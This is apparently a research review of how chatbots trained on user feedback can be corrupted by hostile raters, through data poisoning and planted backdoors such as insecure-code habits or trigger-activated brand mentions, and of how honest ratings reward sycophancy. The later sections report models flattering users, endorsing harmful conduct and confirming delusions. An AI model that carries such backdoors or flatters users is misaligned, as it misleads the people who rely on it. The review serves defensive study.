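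Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 whose behaviour was plainly abnormal, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times. On the stricter setting it flagged 14 users, 13 of them from the abnormal group. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that appears to be the share of flagged users who were abnormal. The test missed 12 of the 25 abnormal users, mainly because they misbehaved only some of the time. An attacker could do the same deliberately. Even so, *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for answers about scientific literature, adopted the test.

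Filtering is difficult partly because a single bad vote often looks reasonable. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that when two answers are about equally good, a careless vote often can't be told apart from an honest but arbitrary one. It suggests comparing users instead, by checking how well the ranking implied by each person's votes agrees with other people's rankings. Asking voters to explain their choices might also discourage careless clicking, though it would presumably discourage some careful voters too.

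Unlike these sites, Facebook could check some of its users' reports independently. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) reported that the company had begun to score users' trustworthiness between zero and one. Facebook told Gizmodo that it scored only people who had flagged a post as false news, and that the score was one signal among many. If a fact-checker had confirmed someone's earlier report, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who flagged articles indiscriminately. Most chatbot answers never reach a fact-checker, so a developer copying this system would have to pay people to check a sample of ratings.

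### What the filters compare against

All these ways of catching bad raters assume that bad raters differ from either the other raters or a reference that the developer trusts. SafetyMix and Chatbot Arena compare each person with the other raters, while Facebook's fact-checkers and Bursztein's golden dataset are trusted references.

Comparing raters with the crowd works only if most of the crowd is reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows why. It describes a method that learns how far to trust each rater while it learns what the raters prefer. A rater's trust value can be positive, close to zero or negative. If it is negative, the method reverses that person's ratings, because someone who always picks the worse answer is as informative as someone who always picks the better one. But the ratings would look exactly the same if the liars were honest and the honest raters were lying,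 so the method has to assume that most raters are reliable. In tests on simulated control tasks, not chatbots, it coped with hostile raters as long as that assumption held. The assumption would fail if dishonest raters outnumbered honest ones on some obscure subject.

A trusted reference doesn't depend on a majority, but it costs money and covers only what somebody has checked. Both approaches can also penalize honest people who are unusual. When SafetyMix contained no trolls, example-level, user-level and combined removal made the classifier slightly worse, because they wrongly flagged some of the helpers' correct labels as sabotage.

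Comparing each user with the crowd doesn't identify honest users who share a bias, because they agree with each other. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, encountered a version of this problem at Meta when they trained a reward model on the heart emojis users gave the company's chatbot. Users tended not to react positively to refusals, even correct ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. The researchers tried to filter out the misleading data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped.

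In the end they did no major filtering and left hostile examples in the data. They relied instead on a separate reward model, trained on experts' safety judgments, to counteract them. In the version they thought was best balanced, the hearts had a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. A low weight limits the harm from both hostile and honest feedback without requiring the developer to tell them apart.

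## Can a few hostile users still corrupt a modern model?

In experiments, a few hundred hostile ratings have changed a model's answers despite being heavily outnumbered. The changes were usually narrow, and the researchers used small models and few of the defences available to a large developer. Developers often assume that honest feedback will outweigh a few hostile ratings, and batch training relies on this because any hostile ratings that filters miss still enter the next batch.

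### One user with a rating button

Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker could write prompts and rate the model's answers, but could not write the answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already described an attack through users' prompts, but in most earlier experiments the attacker could also write the answers.

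An attacker who can only rate answers can't reward one that the model never gives, and rating up an answer that it always gives has no effect. The simulated attacker therefore steered the model into giving the false or harmful answer some of the time, and then rated that answer up.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were hostile, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The researchers trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

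One attack tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The original model chose the false statement 5% of the time when given a true and a false statement about the animal. After training, the model chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the effect.

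Another attack planted false financial news, and the rate at which the model chose the false headline rose from 34% to about 81%. The researchers then varied the mix of hostile and ordinary examples. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The 34% starting rate is high because small models tend to guess on vague financial questions, but the increase is still large.

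One determined person could submit 100 ratings. OpenAI capped prompts for InstructGPT at 200 per user ID, and the same cap on ratings would have let one account supply all the hostile examples. The attacker could also reword the prompts to get past duplicate removal, since the attack worked just as well or slightly better when the researchers varied the wording.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them hostile, and the model still answered open questions about the invented facts or the false news as it would have before the training. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of its answers, but half of those examples were hostile, which is more than a small minority of the feedback.

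Insecure code was easier to teach. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a standard check on whether they had connected to the right server. When only 200 of the 2,000 examples were hostile, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than overwriting what it has learned. The model's training data presumably included plenty of real code with this shortcut, but it contained nothing about the animal.

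The attacker's limited access also made a difference. For comparison, the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data and marked them as good. The model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of its open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach a model new "facts", but this is much harder for a user who can only write prompts and press feedback buttons.

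These results don't show what would happen to a leading commercial model. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to give an attacker's answer 43% of the time, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily resist that step, but they didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings. They also trained on the hostile feedback without trying to filter it and used it as the only reward. A developer might give thumbs ratings a small weight among several signals, as Meta did with its heart emojis, and that would presumably weaken the attack.

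### When the attacker also writes the answers

Researchers have more often studied attackers who can add complete comparisons to the training data, with both the better and the worse answer written in advance. This could happen if a developer downloads a public dataset or hires a dishonest contractor. Such attackers can do more than ordinary users, but studying them helps show which parts of the training process are vulnerable.

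Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. They added poisoned comparisons, equal to 1% to 5% of the original data, to the training data for both the chatbot and its reward model. In each of three further rounds, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot trained on those answers.

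The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset, meaning that the desired mentions increased over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of answers. Ten of the twelve favourable campaigns reached 95% or more of answers, which would be very conspicuous in a real chatbot. Unfavourable campaigns were harder. The poisoned reward models judged ordinary comparisons as accurately as clean ones did, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

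A hostile user with a thumbs button can influence the reward model but can't add example answers for the chatbot to copy. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that such an attacker would probably succeed only if the chatbot already included the mention the attacker wanted in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits Hillel and colleagues' finding that an existing coding habit was easier to strengthen than an invented fact.

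Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. It seldom picked one with a planted mention until most of the candidates contained one. A developer could therefore defend against this attack by training the chatbot and the reward model on data from different sources, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both. Trying to spot the poisoned comparisons is less promising, because they closely resembled the honest ones.

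Some models are much easier to poison than others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open models with 3% of the comparisons poisoned to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. The trigger was supposed to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, it raised the frequency of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer, as they were more vulnerable than smaller ones in one model family and less vulnerable in another.

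The choice of trigger also mattered. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by about 6 points when the trigger was an everyday question, and by more than 90 when it was either of two out-of-place expressions. Unusual triggers work better, but ordinary users will hardly ever type them, so somebody who wants to affect the public needs a common trigger or none at all. Some of the most striking results in this field rely on unusual triggers.

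### Learning a preference without acting on it

Fu and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Some other attacks on DPO have been much less successful. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported an effect of 11% on two-way choices and 5% on open-ended answers. They call this "comparable" to the KTO results, but it is far below 51% or 65%.

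Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, examined why this might happen. They mainly studied supervised fine-tuning, where poisoning 2% to 10% of the examples produced the intended behaviour on 82% to 100% of new test prompts. In a smaller experiment with DPO, 10% of the pairs rewarded unsolicited negative remarks about AI. On new prompts about AI, the share of answers containing such remarks rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters).

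Although both models seldom wrote answers like the poisoned ones, training did teach them to assign those answers a higher probability than their rivals. Pythia did so in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs after training, up from 6.5% before. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

This is possible because DPO compares the two answers in each pair with each other. For a prompt x, the comparison depends on the margin

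log p(preferred answer | x) − log p(rejected answer | x),

measured relative to the model's starting point. Suppose a model originally gives a hostile answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and an honest one with a probability of 1 in 100. Training could cut the honest answer to 1 in 10,000 and leave the hostile one alone. The model would then favour the hostile answer by ten to one, but would be no more likely to write it than before. Wu and colleagues offer this relative objective as a possible explanation, not a proven one. They also ran each experiment only once, so the gap between the two models could partly be luck.

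*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that changing a preference label affects a model less directly and less predictably than changing a numerical reward. An attacker may therefore need several batches to achieve the intended effect.

But DPO is not a dependable defence, since the most vulnerable models in PoisonBench also used it. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the preferences made a 2-billion-parameter image-and-text model give the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task. On two of the tasks, the attack was already strong after the second pass through the data, and further training didn't remove it. Wu and colleagues trained for only one pass, which might explain part of the difference, though the models and attacks also differed in other ways.

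When training a model on mathematics and code, developers can often score its answers automatically, for example by running a program to see whether it works. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this leaves an attacker no outside preference labels to corrupt. But a test can't easily decide whether a reply was tactful or useful, so developers still rely on people for that, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's rewards.

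### Does the number or the share matter?

If an attacker needs to supply 1% of the feedback to have an effect, that means 100 ratings in a batch of 10,000 but 100,000 in a batch of 10 million, so a popular chatbot's size would protect it well. If 100 hostile ratings are enough regardless of the batch size, being popular offers no protection, and a larger service has more users who might attempt an attack.

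The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

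A hundred poisoned documents were too few to corrupt the models, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no noticeable difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in supervised fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service.

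We can't apply the figure of 250 documents directly to thumbs ratings. Each document contained text the attacker had written, while a thumbs-up only makes an existing answer more likely. The trigger also appeared nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicted it. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

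For ratings, the closest evidence is Hillel and colleagues' result with 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones. They also concluded that the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. They explain that hostile examples all push in the same direction, while most other feedback concerns unrelated subjects and doesn't counteract them. This makes sense, and an attacker can exploit it by choosing a topic that nobody else rates. But their largest test had only about 10,000 examples and measured choices between two answers. In a batch of 10 million, the same 100 ratings would be about a thousand times more diluted, and we don't know whether they would still have an effect.

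Other preference experiments suggest that the share of poisoned data may matter after all. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on RLHF by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked across all requests. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues found that the attack's effect grew exponentially with the poisoned share. For Llama 3 8B, each extra percentage point multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four. But they kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, and the results don't separate the two effects.

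In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, adding clean data sometimes made the poison stronger instead of diluting it. In one test, they trained a model on 600 requests in which someone called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an archaic name. Earlier work had found that such training could make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century, but here only 8% of the answers to Michael's later questions sounded that old. The researchers then added 20,000 similar requests from other people, answered with bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72%, while other people continued to get mostly modern answers.

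The extra examples provided a contrast. When every bird question came from Michael, the model could not tell whether the old-fashioned language belonged with birds or with Michael. The modern answers to other people showed that it didn't belong with birds. Clarke and colleagues summarise this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

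Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they match closely. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't rise above about 0.06, however much clean data the developer adds.

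The pattern roughly fits another of the paper's experiments, in which 5,000 poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer Michael in German. The model never did so without clean data, but did 72% of the time with 100,000 matching clean examples. About 500 poisoned examples were needed for any effect. In a second model, however, 50,000 or more poisoned examples worked without any clean data, which the formula can't explain.

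The language models in these experiments were small, and they learned by copying answers, not from ratings. Most feedback on a real chatbot would also be unrelated to any one attack, and unrelated data tended to weaken the effect. Still, the results suggest that a developer might train a trial model on only the suspicious examples and see nothing wrong, even though the same examples could create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the batch. The developer therefore also needs to test a model trained on the whole batch.

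### The record since Tay

There appears to be no confirmed public case since 2016 in which hostile ratings corrupted a deployed chatbot. Tay isn't really one either, since its attackers typed messages instead of rating answers.

The closest recent cases involve material that people planted on the web. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, traces the claim to a coordinated Reddit campaign that had spread fake stories. The search feature cited the fabricated news, so it may have found the stories online without any change to the underlying model.

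In a more doubtful case, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing $2,500 after ChatGPT recommended a fraudulent service while helping him write a trading program, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. The founder of a security firm warned about poisoned training data, but a chatbot can also recommend a bad website because it found the site in a search or made a mistake, and there is no sign that ratings were involved.

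One explanation for the lack of cases is that the defences work. Caps, filters, low weights for thumbs ratings and tests before release make an attack harder. The weak results with DPO and open-ended writing suggest that many attempts would fail even without these defences. If crude attacks often succeeded, we would probably have heard of some by now, because chatbots have a huge number of users and plenty of them post strange answers online.

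Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. In the experiments, poisoned models usually kept their normal scores on general tests, and a backdoor affects only people who use the trigger. The harm may also look like an ordinary error. A programmer who gets insecure code from a chatbot has no reason to suspect sabotage, because chatbots often write insecure code without it. Even someone who did suspect sabotage would need the developer's training records to prove it.

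Perhaps few people have tried to corrupt a chatbot through its feedback. Gmail's spammers had money at stake and could find out fairly quickly whether their mail was getting through. People who rate chatbot answers can't see results that quickly, and it is easier to post false stories where a chatbot's search tool will find them.

The lack of cases is therefore evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks, but it is little evidence against a small campaign to promote a product or a bad coding habit. Developers could learn more by submitting a few hundred misleading ratings through ordinary accounts, running them through their usual filters, and checking whether a trial model trained on the batch had changed. Publishing the results would give outsiders better evidence than the lack of another incident like Tay.

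## Do honest users reward flattery?

Researchers have found signs that honest raters favour answers that agree with them, both in experiments and in ratings of a real chatbot. This bias is usually modest, and it doesn't extend to every kind of flattery.

### Early evidence from paid raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. For each pair, a human rater had chosen the more helpful answer. To learn what the raters were rewarding, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs.

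An answer that agrees with the user may also be better written, so counting how often agreeable answers win would not isolate the effect of agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues instead estimated all the features' effects at once:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters care about that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

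Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers would win at most about 56% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. The researchers had picked the endorsement as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

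A reward model used to train Claude 2 did worse, preferring the endorsement to the full explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the endorsement 95% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect a preference for fuller answers rather than for agreement.

### Advice about personal conflicts

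Most people who ask for advice about a quarrel can't look up whether the advice is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the person asking and whether people like it when they do.

The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 personal questions and statements. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, since on general advice questions humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the chatbots averaged 48 points higher.

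The chatbots also endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For statements describing deception, self-harm and other harmful conduct, the endorsement rate was 47%. The rates for advice questions and harmful statements count only replies that took a clear side, which a typical model did less than a third of the time, so a chatbot that usually avoids taking sides could still have a high rate.

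Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to flattery in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. (A 2025 preprint covered only two experiments with 1,604 people, so older accounts give different totals.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

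In the third experiment, people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' judgment | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
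|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement raised quality ratings by about 9% to 15%. In the first and third experiments, it raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 13%. It also made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the endorsement.

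A warm tone had no significant effect on participants' quality ratings or their intention to return, so they did not seem to be rewarding a pleasant manner. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests they did not think they were rewarding flattery either. An honest rater can therefore give a flattering answer a high score because it seems like good advice.

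The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, but they don't show whether people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. All participants were based in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently to criticism.

### Liking agreement or disliking criticism

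*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper, includes a study in which 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This suggests that many of them knew they were choosing something other than better advice. A developer who treated their choices as judgments of the advice's quality would misinterpret them, even though the choices were honest.

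Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering may not make people like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One had no special instructions about its manner, one was instructed to put accuracy first and disagree when appropriate while staying respectful, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one strongly sycophantic. The researchers assigned 200 people to discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

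Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a small difference.

On one standard test, the ordinary version already agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. People thus gave better ratings to a chatbot that was much easier to talk out of a correct answer. They hadn't seen these test results, and their tasks gave them little opportunity to discover the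 weakness. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback.

Obvious flattery can put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged five kinds of replies about personal and workplace conflicts: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the sycophantic ones. People didn't necessarily find the most flattering replies warmer, either.

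This is compatible with the results from *Science*, because an experiment that compares only disapproval with endorsement can't detect a peak between them. It also suggests that honest ratings would discourage a chatbot from calling every question brilliant, but would be much less likely to discourage one that calmly takes the user's side while sounding fair.

### Ratings of real conversations

Participants in an experiment have to give a rating, and they know researchers are studying them. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the 2023 study, also led an analysis of ratings that people had chosen to give while using Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might weaken users' judgment in one of three ways:

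- Distorted beliefs: Claude might confirm a false belief, for example by replying "CONFIRMED" to a claim that neighbours or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user.
- Outsourced moral judgments: Claude might declare a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, without asking what the user valued.
- Outsourced decisions: Claude might write a complete message to a romantic interest, which the user then sent word for word.

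The researchers call these patterns "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show whether the user was harmed. In a general sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 1,300 showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, though by at most about 20 percentage points, since it could not exceed 100%. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it wasn't simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

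These ratings don't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek reassurance from a chatbot might also rate it generously whatever it tells them. Still, the finding is some evidence against the hope that users would notice such behaviour and mark it down.

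Among conversations in which users seemed to have acted on Claude's influence or adopted its judgments, those involving outsourced moral judgments or decisions had a substantially lower share of positive ratings than the baseline. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This drop can't show how often people who act on harmful advice come to regret it. The classifier identified harmful decisions that users had carried out by looking for regret that they blamed on Claude, and people who say they regret following a chatbot's advice will tend to rate it badly.

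Distorted beliefs were an exception. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, people who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably, and most continued to hold the beliefs. A delayed rating might reveal that a message to an ex-partner was badly judged, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake the user still hasn't noticed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favoured what users seemed to prefer. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot into one of the three patterns, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best answer from larger and larger sets of these. If it had favoured the risky answers, they would have become more common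 among its picks as the sets grew.

Their share hardly changed. The reward model thus didn't show the strong preference that users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage the behaviour either. The conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how often Claude would give such answers to ordinary users.

### Who presses the buttons?

Anthropic warns that the people who rate Claude's answers may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that were especially helpful or especially bad.

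Few users rate answers, and dissatisfied ones seem to do so very rarely. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants. It found only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request and 4,773 in which they rephrased one. That is about 160 repeats for every dislike, though the counts are rough because people sometimes repeat themselves for other reasons and the researchers identified repeats partly by similar wording. An 80% approval rate among users who rate answers therefore doesn't show that 80% of all users are satisfied.

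The Cider Chat study of software developers offers another hint that thumbs ratings overstate users' satisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that about 0.2% of the developers' follow-up messages were extremely negative and only about 0.03% extremely positive. Programmers with a broken program may be unusually irritable, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio among people asking for relationship advice.

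The ratings that users do give depend on much more than the answer. Nie and colleagues at Meta found that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied significantly with what people were doing, such as romantic role-play or generating images. A reward model could therefore predict ratings from the activity without learning what made an answer good. Their reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

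Written complaints are ambiguous too. Liu and colleagues had to consider whether users complained because the model answered badly, because the request was unclear, or because the model refused it.

Some ratings reflect more than a passing mood. Han and colleagues chose heart emojis for training partly because they correlated with longer-term measures, such as whether people kept using the chatbot. But flattery could still explain the correlation, because participants in the *Science* experiments also said they were more likely to return to an adviser who had taken their side.

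We can't tell from this evidence whether users who choose to rate answers are fonder of flattery than users who don't. But in the experiments, the researchers asked every participant for a judgment and still found a preference for agreement, so self-selection can't be the only reason the bias exists. It may make the bias in real ratings larger or smaller.

### Rating answers to your own questions

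A person who presses a thumbs-up button has usually written the prompt, while paid raters often judge answers to prompts someone else wrote. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this difference matters.

They describe two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The rater may think the answer is kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the mistake. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief, so the agreeable answer looks correct. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception usually believes the misconception, whereas an independent rater may not.

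If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues call this the "author-coupling conjecture", which they haven't tested. They expect that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts would also produce more sycophantic models.

Their measure of bias starts with a pair of answers, one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the pair has a score of

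ln(P / (1 − P)).

The score is zero if raters are evenly split and positive if they prefer agreement. The bias for a prompt is the average score over all such pairs.

A few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences in this average. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, for a score of about 0.41 per pair. In a tenth pair, the agreeing answer is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, for a score of about −4.6. The average is then slightly below zero, so by this measure raters favour correction overall even though they prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten.

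The existing evidence doesn't settle the conjecture. The crowdworkers in the 2023 misconception test were independent raters, and they usually preferred the truth, which fits the conjecture. But the test had no comparison group of people who believed the misconceptions.

In the results from *Science*, endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points when people discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined themselves in someone else's. This doesn't show that endorsement matters less in people's own conflicts, because the settings aren't comparable. In all the imagined disputes, other people had judged the poster to be wrong, whereas real conflicts are probably less one-sided. People also discussed their own conflicts in a live chat, but read only a single reply to the imagined ones.

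A better test would ask the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger to rate the same pair of answers, without telling either person which answer was correct. Even if the conjecture is right, independent raters wouldn't remove the bias on subjects where they often share the user's misconception. They might also reward agreement out of kindness.

### Users who object and users who want support

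Many users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, which it praised. Others asked the same question in different ways or compared its answers with those of rival chatbots.

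Many had also found ways around the problem, such as asking neutral questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for, or instructing ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing flattery. One person skipped the compliments and read only the useful part of each answer. Another had switched to a different chatbot.

Ratings may barely reflect these reactions. Someone who skips the compliments can still give a thumbs-up for the useful part, and someone who leaves the chatbot stops rating it. If the people who most dislike flattery are the first to leave, the remaining users will seem more content with it.

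Others recognise the flattery only after it has harmed them. One user was confident that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, then lost all motivation after realising that the chatbot was designed to please. Any ratings this user gave before then would presumably have been favourable.

But Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted affirmation and could explain why. Some were dealing with trauma, depression or isolation, and said a supportive chatbot had helped them through a crisis or helped them recognise that they were being abused. Several compared its manner to the "unconditional positive regard" recommended by the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative. We can't treat these figures as a poll, because they come from matching words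 in posts on a ChatGPT forum, whose members are not typical users.

Honest users' approval doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. A grieving person may reasonably want comfort before advice, and people often let others decide things for them without losing control of their lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect people's lasting wish to defer.

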